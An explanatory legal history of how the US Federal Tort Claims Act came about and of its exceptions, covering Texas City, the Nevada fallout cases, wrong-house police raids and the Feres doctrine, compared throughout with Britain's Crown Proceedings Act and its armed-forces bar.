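Members introduced about 2,100 of these bills in each two-year Congress, or roughly twenty a week, and fewer than 420 became law. Counting the money spent on failed bills, the $125,000 comes to about $300 or more for each bill that passed. Roosevelt noted that some bills awarded the claimant less than $200, so they cost more to pass than they paid out.

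These figures cover private claims of every kind, and Roosevelt said only that a "substantial percentage" involved property damage or personal injury. The money was not significant to a government at war, and he presented the reform mainly as a way to save Congress time. He began his message by asking it to put aside lesser matters, and his only other proposal was to let the Secretary of War decide on bridges over navigable rivers, each of which needed its own act of Congress. He also argued that accident victims deserved the same day in court as contractors, patent owners and shipowners.

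The vetoes gave the president his own reason to want change, since he got the blame for them while the members of Congress who had sponsored the bills got credit for trying. *None for One*, Hoff's study of a century of vetoes of private bills, finds that Roosevelt vetoed nearly sixteen bills for individuals a year, more than any president of the period except Grover Cleveland in his first term. Members rarely refused to sponsor a constituent's bill, even when they expected a veto.

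This also helps to explain why Congress kept the system for so long after Adams and others had condemned it. Schamel thinks the goodwill members could earn from private favours was too attractive to give up. Passing the bills could also take little effort. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Private Legislation* reports that in 1906 the House once passed 320 private pension bills in an hour and a half. Finding out what had happened in an accident, and whose fault it was, took longer.

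### Three bills that nearly passed

The campaign for a general law on accidents began in earnest after the First World War, when the federal government was doing more and injuring more people. From 1924 Edwin Borchard, a law professor at Yale, published a long series of articles on government liability, arguing that immunity rested on a historical mistake. In 1921 another scholar, Ludwik Ehrlich, had concluded that the maxim "the king can do no wrong" originally meant that the king was not allowed to do wrong, in which case it would support the victim.

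The main advocate in Congress was Charles Underhill, a Massachusetts representative who had sponsored the 1922 Act. He thought it wrong for the government to impose rules on citizens that it did not follow itself, and said this was having "a very bad effect on the minds of the people". In 1929 both houses passed his bill to allow lawsuits for up to $50,000 for property damage and $7,500 for personal injury. The lower limit for injuries suggests that Congress was still nervous about open-ended claims.

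President Calvin Coolidge did not sign the bill, and because Congress had ended its session, it died without a formal veto message, which is known as a pocket veto. The bill would have had the Comptroller General, who audited federal spending, defend the government against these claims instead of the Attorney General, who normally did that job. The Federal Judicial Center gives this as the reason for the veto. Borchard, writing a few years later, used the safer wording that it was "presumably" the reason. If he was right, a dispute between two offices over who would defend the government delayed the reform by seventeen years.

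Redrafting the bill to satisfy the Attorney General should have been easy, but the Depression took over Congress's agenda. From 1938 successive Attorneys General recommended a new version. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, endorsed it and in 1940 sent a brief to members of both houses' judiciary committees. The House passed a bill in the Congress of 1939–40, but the Senate's version never got out of committee. The Senate passed a bill on 30 March 1942, ten weeks after Roosevelt's message. The House did not, although a majority of its Judiciary Committee was in favour. Armstrong and Cockrill, one of whom was president of the American Bar Association, had written that the bill would probably become law. Shimomura reports that many members were still satisfied with the old system and called the proposal "highly dangerous to our Government".

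Each house voted for the principle twice between 1929 and 1942. The named supporters were professors, bar associations and government lawyers, much like those in Britain, and none was an organisation of injured people.

### How it finally passed

Congress had last reorganised itself in 1921, and by the end of the Second World War many members thought it could no longer do its job. A. S. Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma representative who led the campaign for change, said that 435 saints could not do the work with the tools the House had. His explanation of the House's version of the bill, *Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (Monroney, 1946), described 48 House committees with overlapping duties, six of them dealing with public land. The reorganisation reduced the number of House committees to 19.

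Monroney's explanation covered tort claims under the heading "Saving congressional time". He complained that Congress acted as the town council for Washington, settled private claims and passed bills on pensions and bridges. The new law would turn accident claims over to departments and courts because Congress was "poorly equipped to settle" them. With the other changes, this would let members go home at the end of July each year, after nearly continuous sessions since 1940. The same bill offered members higher pay and a pension.

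The Federal Tort Claims Act became the fourth of the law's six parts, between parts on registering lobbyists and on bridges. President Harry Truman signed the law on 2 August 1946. Few people had discussed the part on torts. Shimomura found that opponents of the reorganisation concentrated on other parts, and that one senator dismissed this one as "purely a legal matter".

Section 131 of the U.S. Congress' *Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (1946) stopped both houses from considering private bills for injuries or damage that a claimant could now take to court. It also banned private bills for most pensions, for bridges and for correcting military records. The ban is the clearest evidence in the law that the reform was meant to reduce private bills as well as help victims, because Congress could have let victims sue and still kept private bills as an extra route.

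The trigger was therefore the campaign to reorganise Congress. The lag was 59 years if counted from 1887, when the House voted to let courts hear tort claims, or 17 years if counted from 1929, when both houses passed a full tort claims bill. The 1929 bill is closer to the British committee's draft of 1927, since both were complete schemes that the executive stopped.

Harm had some influence, because each accident could lead to another bill and a growing government caused more accidents. But the number of claims does not explain why Congress acted in 1946. The House received over 1,600 private petitions a year in the decade to 1848, while Roosevelt's figures work out at about 1,050 private claim bills a year. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one includes contract claims that later went to the Court of Claims, but they give no sign that the burden was at a record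 level in the 1940s. The rest of Congress's work had grown, so members had less patience for claims.

### The bomber and the Empire State Building

A better-known story credits the Act to a plane crash. On 28 July 1945 an Army B-25 bomber, lost in fog over Manhattan, flew into the upper floors of the Empire State Building. The crash killed the three men on board and eleven other people. Newsday (2025) wrote that the accident "led to passage" of the Act. Radio Diaries' *The View from the 79th Floor* (2025) goes further and presents the crash as having prompted the first law that let citizens sue the federal government.

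The second version is wrong, since people had been suing the government over contracts since the 1850s and over collisions at sea since the 1920s. The dates are also evidence against the weaker version. By the time of the crash, both houses had passed the 1929 bill, the House had passed another around 1940, the Senate had passed one in 1942, and Roosevelt had specifically asked for the reform.

Congress backdated the Act to cover claims arising on or after 1 January 1945. Supporters of the story can point out that this includes the crash, but a law written for the crash had no need to go back seven months before it. The date is two days before the Congress that passed the Act first met, so backdating let members clear away the claims that had arisen during their own term, whatever had caused them.

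*Niagara Fire Ins. Co. v. United States* (1948), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes what happened to the claims from the crash. The owners of the Empire State Building and a neighbouring building, and some tenants next door, claimed compensation from the War Department for their damaged property. On the department's recommendation, Congress paid whatever insurance had not covered. The insurance companies asked for a private act, the traditional method, to recover what they had paid out. On 24 July 1946 the House Committee on Claims recommended paying them, but nine days later the new Act became law, with its ban on private bills. The insurers' bill went no further, and they had to sue instead.

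So the old system was handling these claims when Congress replaced it, and it was working at least for property damage. The court said one of the main reasons for the Act was to move a burdensome and expensive task out of Congress. It did not mention the crash as a cause, although the case was about the crash. Judge Harold Medina described the Act as the "culmination of years of patient effort".

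The crash may have had a smaller influence, by encouraging Congress to narrow one exception. The 1942 bill, as Armstrong and Cockrill summarised it, excluded the activities of the armed forces in wartime. That would have barred claims from the crash, which happened while the country was still at war with Japan. The 1946 Act excluded only "combatant activities", and a bomber being ferried between airfields was not in combat. But the new wording also allowed claims from people hit by Army lorries at home since January 1945, and there were presumably many more of them than victims of the crash.

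### What the Act covered and what it left out

The Act made the United States liable for the negligence of its employees at work as if it were "a private person", under the law of the state where the accident happened. Britain's Act used nearly the same wording a year later. Neither law required the victim to name the careless employee.

Earlier bills had limited how much a court could award. Roosevelt had suggested $7,500, and the 1942 bill allowed $10,000. The 1946 Act set no limit but ruled out punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Government departments could settle claims of up to $1,000 themselves. Larger claims went to a federal judge, without a jury, and lawyers could take at most 20 percent of what a claimant won in court. A judgment ended any claim against the employee, whether the claimant had won or lost.

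The Act then listed twelve exceptions. The main ones were claims over:

- the way officials used, or failed to use, a "discretionary function", even if they abused it;
- lost or delayed mail;
- taxes, customs duties and goods that officers had detained;
- deliberate wrongs such as assault, false arrest, libel and deceit;
- the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime;
- anything that happened in a foreign country;
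- the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that ran dams and power stations in the South.

The others dealt with such matters as quarantines, ships in the Panama Canal and the Treasury's management of money.

We can identify the supporters of only some of these exceptions. The executive branch defended the discretionary function exception. At the 1942 congressional hearings, its representative said that nobody should be able to use a damages suit to test whether a law was constitutional, a regulation legal or an official's policy choice wise. He applied the same reasoning to spending federal money and carrying out federal projects. Armstrong and Cockrill thought that a companion clause, covering employees who took due care in carrying out a law, was meant to protect the government from strict liability for dams, irrigation and flood control. The courts had to decide how much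 the word "discretionary" covered, beginning with litigation over the 1947 disaster at Texas City.

The House Judiciary Committee added the Tennessee Valley Authority exception in 1942. People could still sue the Authority directly, because the Act took away agencies' ability to be sued in their own names only for claims that it covered. The committee also removed an exception for nuisance, such as smoke or noise that nobody had caused carelessly, because it thought the due-care clause already dealt with such cases.

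The best evidence about the other exceptions is the list itself. The Post Office, the Treasury and the customs service each got an exception for the work that brought them into contact with the most people, as the British Post Office did in 1947. Krent's defence of immunity, which keeps it for policy decisions but not for ordinary accidents, fits the American Act rather well on discretion and road accidents. It does not explain the exception for mail, or the one for deliberate wrongs, which left victims of careless federal officers better able to sue the government than victims of violent ones.

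In 1950 the Supreme Court added an exception that Congress had not listed, barring claims by members of the armed forces for injuries in ordinary service.

Private bills became less common after 1946 but did not disappear. According to the House Committee on the Judiciary, their share of the measures Congress enacted fell from 55 percent to 34 percent. The ban applied only to claims that the Act allowed in court, so people whose injuries fell under an exception could still ask Congress for help, as Baker had. In the Congress of 1967–68 the committee received 779 private claims bills of all kinds, and 116 of them, about 15 percent, became law, which was no better than the rate Roosevelt had complained about.

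## Texas City, nuclear fallout and mistaken police raids: what the 1946 Act left out

The Federal Tort Claims Act was eight months old when two ships carrying fertiliser exploded at Texas City, a port on the Gulf of Mexico, in the worst industrial disaster in American history. Thousands of people sued the government under the new Act. The trial judge found the government negligent, but they still lost because its mistakes fell within one of the Act's exceptions. In 1987, people who had lived near the nuclear test site in Nevada lost because of the same exception. A different exception protected the government in 1973, when federal drug agents raided two families' homes by mistake. Congress responded to all three episodes, but it changed what people could sue for only after the raids.

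### The explosion

After the Second World War the United States had to feed the people of the countries it occupied. Shipping enough food was impractical, so in 1946 it began making fertiliser for them in disused munitions plants. The main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, which is also used in explosives. Private companies ran the plants under an Army plan that specified a waxy coating to keep the fertiliser dry, the temperature for filling the paper bags, and the labels. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), by April 1947 the French government had bought some of this fertiliser and was shipping it through Texas City.

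On the morning of 16 April a fire broke out in the hold of the *Grandcamp*, and about an hour later the ship exploded. A second ship, the *High Flyer*, exploded that night. According to Fitzpatrick's *Texas City Disaster*, the town's memorial records 576 people killed, 178 of them listed as missing. The explosions also injured about 3,500 people, in a town of 16,000, and caused about $100 million in property damage.

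About 8,485 people brought some 273 lawsuits, according to the appeals judge Rives (1952) in *In re Texas City Disaster Litigation*. Their claims came to about $200 million. The two sides agreed to try one case first, over the death of Henry Dalehite, and to apply its findings on negligence to all the cases.

In 1950 the trial judge awarded the Dalehite family $75,000. He found "blunders, mistakes, and acts of negligence" from the start of the programme. The government's early experiments had given it reason for suspicion, but it had not followed them up. The coating made the fertiliser easier to ignite. Workers had packed it hot, in paper bags with no warning on the labels, and it was still hot when it reached Texas. The bags tore, and the scraps mixed with the fertiliser and made it more likely to burn.

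The appeals court unanimously reversed this judgment. According to the ABA Journal's *April 16, 1947*, the government argued before the Supreme Court that Congress had meant the Act to cover small accidents, not catastrophes costing $200 million. The government won by four votes to three in June 1953.

### How the Supreme Court read the exception

Justice Stanley Reed, who wrote the majority opinion, did not decide whether the Army had been careless. The discretionary function exception protects the government even when officials abuse their discretion, so proving negligence would not have been enough. The victims had to show that the officials had not used discretion at all. They argued that the cabinet had used discretion when it decided to send fertiliser abroad, but that everything afterwards was ordinary manufacturing. Reed held that the officials who drew up the plans and specifications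 had used discretion too. The exception also covered the subordinates who followed those plans, because otherwise the government could be sued as soon as somebody carried out a protected decision.

Reed applied this even to the bagging temperature. In January 1947, after a fire in a railway wagon carrying the fertiliser, the railways' explosives bureau suggested bagging it at a lower temperature. When the Army asked the plants, two that had made the Texas City fertiliser replied that they bagged it at about 200 degrees Fahrenheit and advised against a change, because cooling it first would raise costs or reduce output. Reed held that the Act did not let courts call this kind of decision negligent.

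The victims also argued for strict liability. Reed answered that the Act covered only a "negligent or wrongful act", so the government could not be strictly liable however dangerous its activities were.

Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote that the majority had merely changed the old maxim that the King can do no wrong to "The King can do only little wrongs". He accepted that nobody should be able to sue over the decision to send fertiliser abroad. But he found no sign that anyone senior had knowingly accepted the risk of an explosion, so a ruling for the victims would not make officials timid about policy. He distinguished between acts that only a government can perform, such as regulating an industry, and the "housekeeping side" of its work, where it makes, stores and ships goods as companies do. A company that balances cost against safety is liable if it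 does so carelessly, and Jackson thought the government should be too.

A House committee had given Reed some support by writing that the exception would cover discretionary acts even if officials performed them negligently. But its examples were the Treasury's power to freeze assets and the work of regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, neither of which resembles running a fertiliser factory. Jackson's reading also fits better with an Act that makes the government liable as if it were a private person.

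### The payment for Texas City

The victims could still ask Congress for help, as people had done before 1946. After the ruling, their representative in the House, Clark Thompson, introduced a bill to compensate them (The Saturday Evening Post, *Death on the Water Front*, 1957). In the resulting law, *Public Law 378* (1955), Congress accepted the "compassionate responsibility" of the United States for the losses, wording that allowed it to pay without admitting that it owed anything.

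The Secretary of the Army, whose department had made the fertiliser, decided the claims. He had to determine only whether the explosions had caused a loss, how much to pay and to whom, so claimants did not have to prove negligence again. Congress limited each award to $25,000, deducted most insurance payments and refused to reimburse insurers. Only people who had sued by April 1950 could claim, except those who had been unable to sue, such as children. By 1957 the Army had made 1,394 awards totalling nearly $17 million, or about $12,000 each. The total was less than a tenth of what the victims had sued for, and they had waited eight years for the law to pass.

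Congress had to keep correcting the scheme. *Public Law 86-381* (1959) reopened it for deaths and serious permanent disabilities, including those of people who had never sued. It also included a clause, in effect a private bill, for a dissolved company with two shareholders. *Private Law 93-81* (July 1974) awarded $12,500 to a New Orleans woman for a Texas City claim, 27 years after the explosion.

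None of this helped people hurt elsewhere. After an explosion at an ordnance plant in Bowie County, Texas, harmed people in July 1963, the U.S. Congress had to pass another special act, again limiting each claim to $25,000.

### The later test for discretion

For thirty years after *Dalehite*, some judges tried to narrow it by holding the government liable for carelessness at the "operational" level, below the people who made plans. In 1955, for example, the Supreme Court let a tugboat company sue over a lighthouse that the Coast Guard had failed to keep lit. In a 1984 case about aircraft inspections, the Court rejected this approach and said that the nature of the decision mattered, not the rank of the person who made it.

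The modern test comes from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without the test data that its own rules required. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. The Tenth Circuit (1997), a federal appeals court, set out the test that judges have used since:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a law, regulation or policy said exactly what to do, there was no discretion and the exception does not apply.
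2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that depends on social, economic or political policy? If not, the exception does not apply either.

The vaccine claim survived because the agency had no choice about collecting the data. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), about federal regulators who became involved in running a troubled Texas savings institution, the Court added that day-to-day management can also involve policy. A judge has to consider whether the decision could have been based on policy, whatever the official was actually thinking. The Court gave the example of an official who drives carelessly on government business. Driving involves choices, but they have nothing to do with policy, so the victim can sue.

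The bagging temperature in the Texas City case shows how the test works. No law or regulation fixed the temperature, so the Army had a choice. The plants wanted to keep it high to save money and maintain output, in a programme meant to prevent hunger and unrest in occupied countries. Jackson's objection that every manufacturer weighs cost against safety is still good, but a judge could easily conclude that the decision might have been based on policy. The victims would probably lose again. They would have a better chance if the Army's plan had set a maximum temperature and a worker had ignored it.

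The test therefore gives agencies a reason to write vague safety rules, since breaking a precise rule can make the government liable.

### Downwind of the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had a legal duty to protect public health but could decide how to do it. Nearly 1,200 people sued over about 500 deaths and injuries, mostly from cancer, that they blamed on fallout, radioactive dust that the wind carried to their towns. According to Monson (1985), they filed the case, *Allen v. United States*, in 1979, after learning about their exposure.

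The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, chose 24 claims to try first. The trial lasted thirteen weeks, and his decision took another seventeen months. In 1984 he ruled for the victims on nine claims and for the government on fourteen, and left one undecided. He criticised the Commission for not measuring each resident's exposure and for warning people inadequately. It had chosen not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

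The appeals court reversed all nine awards. Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, wrote that nobody had shown any case in which staff at the site ignored a specific safety procedure. They had followed the Commission's plans, and the victims argued that the plans should have been better. Logan thought this argument was "probably correct" but not enough to win, because the exception covered decisions about how to protect the public. The court did not review whether fallout had caused the cancers. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 1988, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada noted a year later in *Roberts v. United States*.

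The claims would probably also have failed under the two-step test. Congress had given the Commission no detailed instructions that it could have violated, and the Commission's plans balanced health against national security, public alarm and cost. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result but thought it unfair. He wrote that the Act had become largely a false promise in all but "fender benders" and perhaps some medical cases, and that only Congress could help the victims.

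In October 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which apologized on behalf of the nation and set up a trust fund in the Treasury. People who had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests, usually for at least two years, and later developed one of the listed cancers could claim $50,000. Uranium miners with certain lung diseases could claim $100,000. Courts had also rejected a lawsuit by miners over the government's failure to warn them about radiation in the mines.

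Even without the exception, many victims could never have proved their cases in court, because a doctor cannot tell a cancer that fallout caused from one that would have developed anyway. The fund required claimants to show only that they had a qualifying disease and had been in a qualifying place on the qualifying dates. In return, anyone who accepted the money gave up any further claim against the government over the exposure.

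Claimants still depended on Congress to make them eligible and to fund their payments. In 2000 the fund ran short, and the Justice Department had to send some successful claimants letters promising to pay them later. By June 2024, when Congress let the scheme expire, it had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people. Congress revived it in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law, which raised the payment for people living downwind to $100,000. The law also extended the scheme to New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb test had taken place 80 years earlier, and to several areas contaminated by nuclear waste. People in New Mexico have until the end of 2027 to claim.

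### The raids in Collinsville

On the evening of 23 April 1973, federal narcotics agents working with local police broke into two homes in Collinsville, Illinois, without warrants. Neither household had anything to do with drugs. In the first house, the agents handcuffed Herbert Giglotto and held a gun to his head while they searched. Later that night they burst in on Donald and Virginia Askew.

The families could not sue the government, because the 1946 Act excluded deliberate wrongs such as assault and false arrest. They could sue the agents personally under the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Bivens*, but the agents might not be able to pay. Britain had faced the same practical problem more than a century earlier, with the workmen who burned down Parliament.

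The Justice Department already had a broader plan. In September 1973 members of the House introduced a bill, with the department's support, that would have let people sue the government over assaults and false arrests by any federal employee. In exchange, nobody could have sued the employee. The House Judiciary Committee's printed hearings, *Federal Tort Claims Amendments* (1974), show that the bill would also have limited damages for things like pain and suffering to $5,000 in claims for breach of the Constitution. Irving Jaffe, who presented the bill for the department, described its main purpose as making the government the only defendant. Congress did not make that exchange in 1974, and federal employees got general protection from ordinary negligence suits only in 1988.

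Congress chose a narrower change. The Senate added it to a bill on reorganising federal drug enforcement, and it became law on 16 March 1974, less than eleven months after the raids. It let people sue the government when federal law enforcement officers committed assault, battery, false arrest, false imprisonment, malicious prosecution or abuse of process. It covers officers with legal power to search, seize evidence or make arrests, and in 2013 the Supreme Court applied it to prison guards. The Collinsville families could not use it because it covered only claims that arose after it became law.

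### Martin v. United States

In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house near Atlanta, Georgia. The Institute for Justice, which represented the family, says in *Unanimous Supreme Court Victory! For Victims Of FBI Wrong-House Raid* (2025) that the agents broke down the door, set off a grenade and held Trina Martin, her partner and her seven-year-old son at gunpoint. The team's commander blamed his personal GPS device, which he threw away before anyone could examine it.

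Lower courts ruled for the government. The appeals court held that the 1974 amendment exempted claims for deliberate wrongs from the discretionary function exception, which helped the family. But it also held that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, protected the government when its officers' actions had some connection with federal policy. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both holdings. It ruled that the Supremacy Clause gives the government no defence to a claim under the Act, and that the amendment overrides only the exception for deliberate wrongs (SCOTUSblog, *Martin v. United States*, 2025).

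The family could therefore continue its lawsuit but still had to overcome the exception that had defeated the victims at Texas City and in Nevada. According to the opinion quoted by North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the exception applied and, if it did not, whether Georgia law would make a private person liable.

At the hearing the government's lawyer had argued that stopping to check the house number could have exposed the agents to gunfire, which would make not checking a policy choice. The agents are better compared to the careless driver in *Gaubert*. Agents have to make choices on the way to a house, but going to the wrong one serves no policy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, urged courts to interpret the exception with the raids that led to the amendment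 in mind.

### Why only the 1974 amendment helped later victims

The Texas City law paid for a single disaster, and the radiation fund paid for a longer list of past exposures. Both left the discretionary function exception as it was, so later victims of dangerous government programmes would have to persuade Congress to pass another law. The 1974 amendment removed part of another exception, so anyone whom a federal officer beats or wrongly arrests now has a claim without a new law, although *Martin* shows that the claim can still fail. The amendment did not help the two families whose experience had prompted it.

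Cost is a more plausible explanation for the difference than the amount of harm. Texas City killed hundreds of people and the Collinsville raids killed nobody, but the raids led Congress to change the law. Congress could expect claims over police violence to be fairly small and could define them in a sentence. Narrowing the discretionary function exception would have exposed the Treasury to claims on the scale of Texas City and let judges review decisions about foreign aid or nuclear weapons. Also, few politicians would defend breaking into the wrong house as a policy, whereas many were prepared to defend nuclear testing.

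The raids do support one part of the hypothesis about harm, since a specific injury triggered a change in the law. The change was small and took months rather than decades. Congress has been slower to reopen the exceptions that protect ordinary government work. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the exception for lost mail protects the government even when postal workers deliberately refuse to deliver it, according to the *Federal Tort Claims Act* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

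## Injured soldiers: Britain ended its exception in 1987 and the United States kept its own

On 15 May 1987 Britain repealed section 10 of the 1947 Act, which had stopped most members of the armed forces from suing over injuries on duty. Three days later the US Supreme Court voted five to four to keep a similar bar, which it had added to the American Act in 1950. In both countries, governments had defended the bar with much the same arguments about discipline and pensions, and injured people had objected to it for years.

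### What section 10 barred

Under section 10, neither the Crown nor the person responsible had to pay damages when a member of the forces on duty injured or killed a colleague who was also on duty, or who was on a service ship, aircraft, vehicle or site. The section also barred claims over defective equipment and dangerous premises. The bar applied only if a minister certified that the forces would treat the injury as due to service for pension purposes, according to the full text set out by the Court of Appeal in *Matthews v Ministry of Defence* (2002).

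This took away a right that soldiers already had, at least on paper. Before 1947 a soldier could sue the colleague who had injured him, except over what happened in battle. Shawcross, the Attorney-General, told the Commons that such lawsuits were very infrequent, according to Hansard. He defended the clause by arguing that military training had to be dangerous, since troops practised with live ammunition and destroyers manoeuvred at night without lights, which would be extremely blameworthy in private citizens. He also argued that no officer should have to fear owing damages for a mistake, and that a soldier forced out of the services by injury generally received a pension worth as much as the damages he might have won.

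The Opposition's spokesman accepted the clause but said that pensions would then have to be high. J. S. C. Reid, a lawyer in the Commons who later became a senior judge, called the reasoning behind it "departmental obscurantism". Jowitt, who had included the clause under pressure from the Service Departments, told the Lords that he had to get the clause passed unchanged or withdraw the whole bill. MPs recalled both remarks forty years later when they debated the repeal (Hansard, 1987).

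### The campaign for repeal

By the 1970s the pension argument was failing. Courts had raised the damages they awarded to civilians, sometimes to ten or more times what a serviceman received for a similar injury. MPs heard about a young sailor who had expected to become a professional boxer but was badly burned in an accident in a naval fire-training tunnel. The boxing authorities refused him a licence. Because he could still do part-time labouring, he qualified for only a 20 percent pension, whereas a civilian could have claimed damages for the lost career.

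John Loveridge, a Conservative MP, tried to change the law in 1975 and failed under a Labour government. In October 1983 a Conservative government set up a group of officials to review section 10. While they worked, relatives of the dead and injured began to organise. Carol Mills, whose 18-year-old son Jonathan was a naval apprentice, lost him when a guided missile went off by mistake and the blast killed him as he stood behind it. She led the Section Ten Abolition Group, which began in 1986. Its members included people disabled in accidents and the family of a naval officer who died of an asbestos cancer. Jack Ashley, a Labour MP, led the campaign in Parliament. The largest group of protesters was veterans of Britain's nuclear tests in Australia and the Pacific, in which about 20,000 servicemen had taken part.

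In March 1986 Labour members of a parliamentary committee asked the Ministry of Defence to publish its review and prepare to amend the law, but the ministers on the committee voted against this. On 8 December the Defence Secretary, George Younger, announced that the government now wanted repeal because court damages could considerably exceed the benefits a serviceman received (Hansard, 1986). A speaker in the Lords debate added that many injured civilians could get largely comparable benefits and also sue (Hansard, 1987).

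Younger had no room for a bill in the government's timetable, so he offered to support one from an ordinary MP. Such bills usually fail for lack of time, and MPs draw lots for the few good slots. Winston Churchill, a Conservative MP and grandson of the wartime prime minister, had won one of these slots. He presented his bill two days after Younger's announcement, with sponsors from several parties (Hansard, 1986). The ministry's officials helped draft it, and the Commons passed it without amendment (Hansard, 1987). It became law just over five months after the announcement.

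The ministry dealt with the worry about discipline by promising to pay any damages a serviceman owed to a colleague who sued him over his work. Roger Freeman, the junior minister, said he had visited units at home and abroad to satisfy himself that training would not suffer. He expected compensation to cost at most £10.4 million a year after about ten years, though he called the figure highly speculative. Lawyers and extra staff would cost almost as much again, which outraged Churchill. The Act also let the government bring section 10 back in a national emergency or for warlike operations abroad.

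Ashley thought the ministers had given way to "intense political pressure", while Freeman credited the careful work of the review. The dates partly support both. The review began more than two years before Mills's group, so the group did not cause it, but ministers reversed themselves in the same year that the group started lobbying. This is better evidence that harm influenced the law than anything in the history of the 1947 Act, because here the injured and bereaved organised and won. Even so, nobody in the debate showed that accidents had become more common. The change ministers cited was the growing gap between a soldier's pension and a civilian's damages.

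### Veterans the repeal left out

The repeal did not apply to injuries from anything done before the *Crown Proceedings (Armed Forces) Act 1987* passed. Younger said legislation was for the future and it would be wrong to make people liable for past acts. Churchill added that no cut-off date would be fair and that old cases would lack witnesses and papers. Ashley replied that the ministry would pay, so no individual would lose anything. He called the exclusion "a shabby act of betrayal" because it left out the people who had campaigned. The government conceded only that it would make voluntary payments for valid claims that arose between its announcement and the new law.

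The government insisted that radiation from the nuclear tests had harmed nobody. Yet Churchill quoted a parliamentary briefing about a widow who had received a section 10 certificate in 1980. The certificate attributed her husband's death to his service on Christmas Island, a test site, and this admission prevented her from suing.

Alan Matthews challenged the exclusion in court. He had served as a naval electrical mechanic between 1955 and 1968 and said he had worked in boiler rooms full of asbestos dust. In 1999 a doctor found scarring around his lungs. In 2002 the minister certified that the forces would treat any such injury as due to service, but the Court of Appeal understood that Matthews was not disabled enough to get a pension. The certificate therefore blocked his claim without giving him any money, which seems to conflict with what Shawcross had told the Commons.

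Matthews argued that section 10 breached his right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not. *Navy man fights on for human rights*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reported that hundreds of other claims depended on his final appeal, which he lost in the House of Lords in February 2003. Bagshaw (2003), an Oxford law lecturer, explains that the Convention protects access to a court for people who have a legal right to enforce, but does not tell states which rights to create. The Lords held that section 10 had preserved part of the old rule that the King can do no wrong, so Matthews had never had a right to damages. They thought the certificate existed to help claimants get pensions, not to let ministers stop lawsuits. Four months later the government said it had no plans to compensate people injured before 1987,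 and repeated the argument about cut-off dates (Hansard, 2003).

### Claims from the battlefield

No government used its power to revive section 10 for the war in Iraq. When soldiers and their families sued over that war, the ministry relied instead on combat immunity, the judge-made rule that nobody is liable for negligence in active operations against an enemy. One group of claims concerned British tanks that fired on their own side, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injuring two others. The claimants blamed the ministry rather than the crews, saying it had failed to equip the tanks properly or to train soldiers to recognise friendly vehicles. Other claims concerned soldiers killed when bombs exploded beside their lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers.

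The UK Supreme Court, in *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), let all the claims go to trial. By four votes to three, it held that combat immunity does not extend to planning and preparation for operations. The immunity did not cover the tank claims because they concerned decisions made far from the pressures of battle. One negligence claim over the Land Rovers was less clear, so a trial judge would have to hear the evidence. The majority excluded high-level policy and battlefield decisions from the human rights claims, but did not exclude everything in between. The dissenting judges thought courts should not decide most of these questions.

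Parliament responded partly by tightening time limits. Judges can normally allow a late injury claim if it is fair to do so. The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 removed that discretion for claims from overseas operations brought more than six years after the injury, or after the claimant found out about it. The limit applies to injured British soldiers as well as to foreign civilians, but the Act did not restore section 10.

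### The American exception

The American exception comes from *Feres v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court decided three claims together. Rudolph Feres died in a barracks fire that his widow blamed on the Army's negligence. An Army surgeon left a 30-inch towel inside another soldier, and a third died after treatment by Army surgeons. The Court held that the 1946 Act did not cover injuries "incident to military service".

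The Act contains no such exception. It excludes combatant activities in wartime, and a year before *Feres* the Court had thought this showed that Congress had soldiers in mind and did not mean to exclude them all. That earlier case let two brothers' claims proceed after an Army truck hit their car while they were on leave. Thomas (2025), dissenting in *Carter v. United States*, traces what happened to the reasons the Court gave in 1950:

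- No private person can raise an army, so the Act's comparison with "a private individual" could not apply. The Court dropped this reason in the 1955 lighthouse case.
- The relationship between soldiers and the government is federal, and it would be irrational for it to vary with the law of each state. In 1963 the Court let federal prisoners sue, although the same objection applied to them.
- Injured soldiers already receive veterans' benefits. In 1954 the Court had let a veteran sue despite his benefits, because Congress had not made them the only remedy.

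The Court then mainly argued that lawsuits would make judges second-guess military orders and weaken discipline. In 1987 it heard the case of a Coast Guard pilot's widow, who blamed civilian air traffic controllers for his death. Her case did not question any military decision, so discipline was a weak reason to reject it. The majority ruled against her, returning to the earlier reasons about state law and benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called *Feres* "clearly wrong".

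Judges and scholars have criticised the rule ever since. Thomas points out that it depends on who was injured, although the risk to discipline depends on whose decision the court examines. A civilian can sue over an order even when a soldier injured by the same order cannot. Soldiers can also already ask judges to block military orders, and blocking an order interferes with command more than paying damages afterwards. Thomas cites a family that received $500,000 in benefits when a court might have awarded $2 million to $3 million.

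The benefits reach soldiers who could never prove that anyone was negligent, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. A lawsuit over a training accident might well also require a judge to question a commander. These are reasons for a narrow exception covering military judgment, but they do not justify the result in a case that the Supreme Court declined to hear on 24 November 2025.

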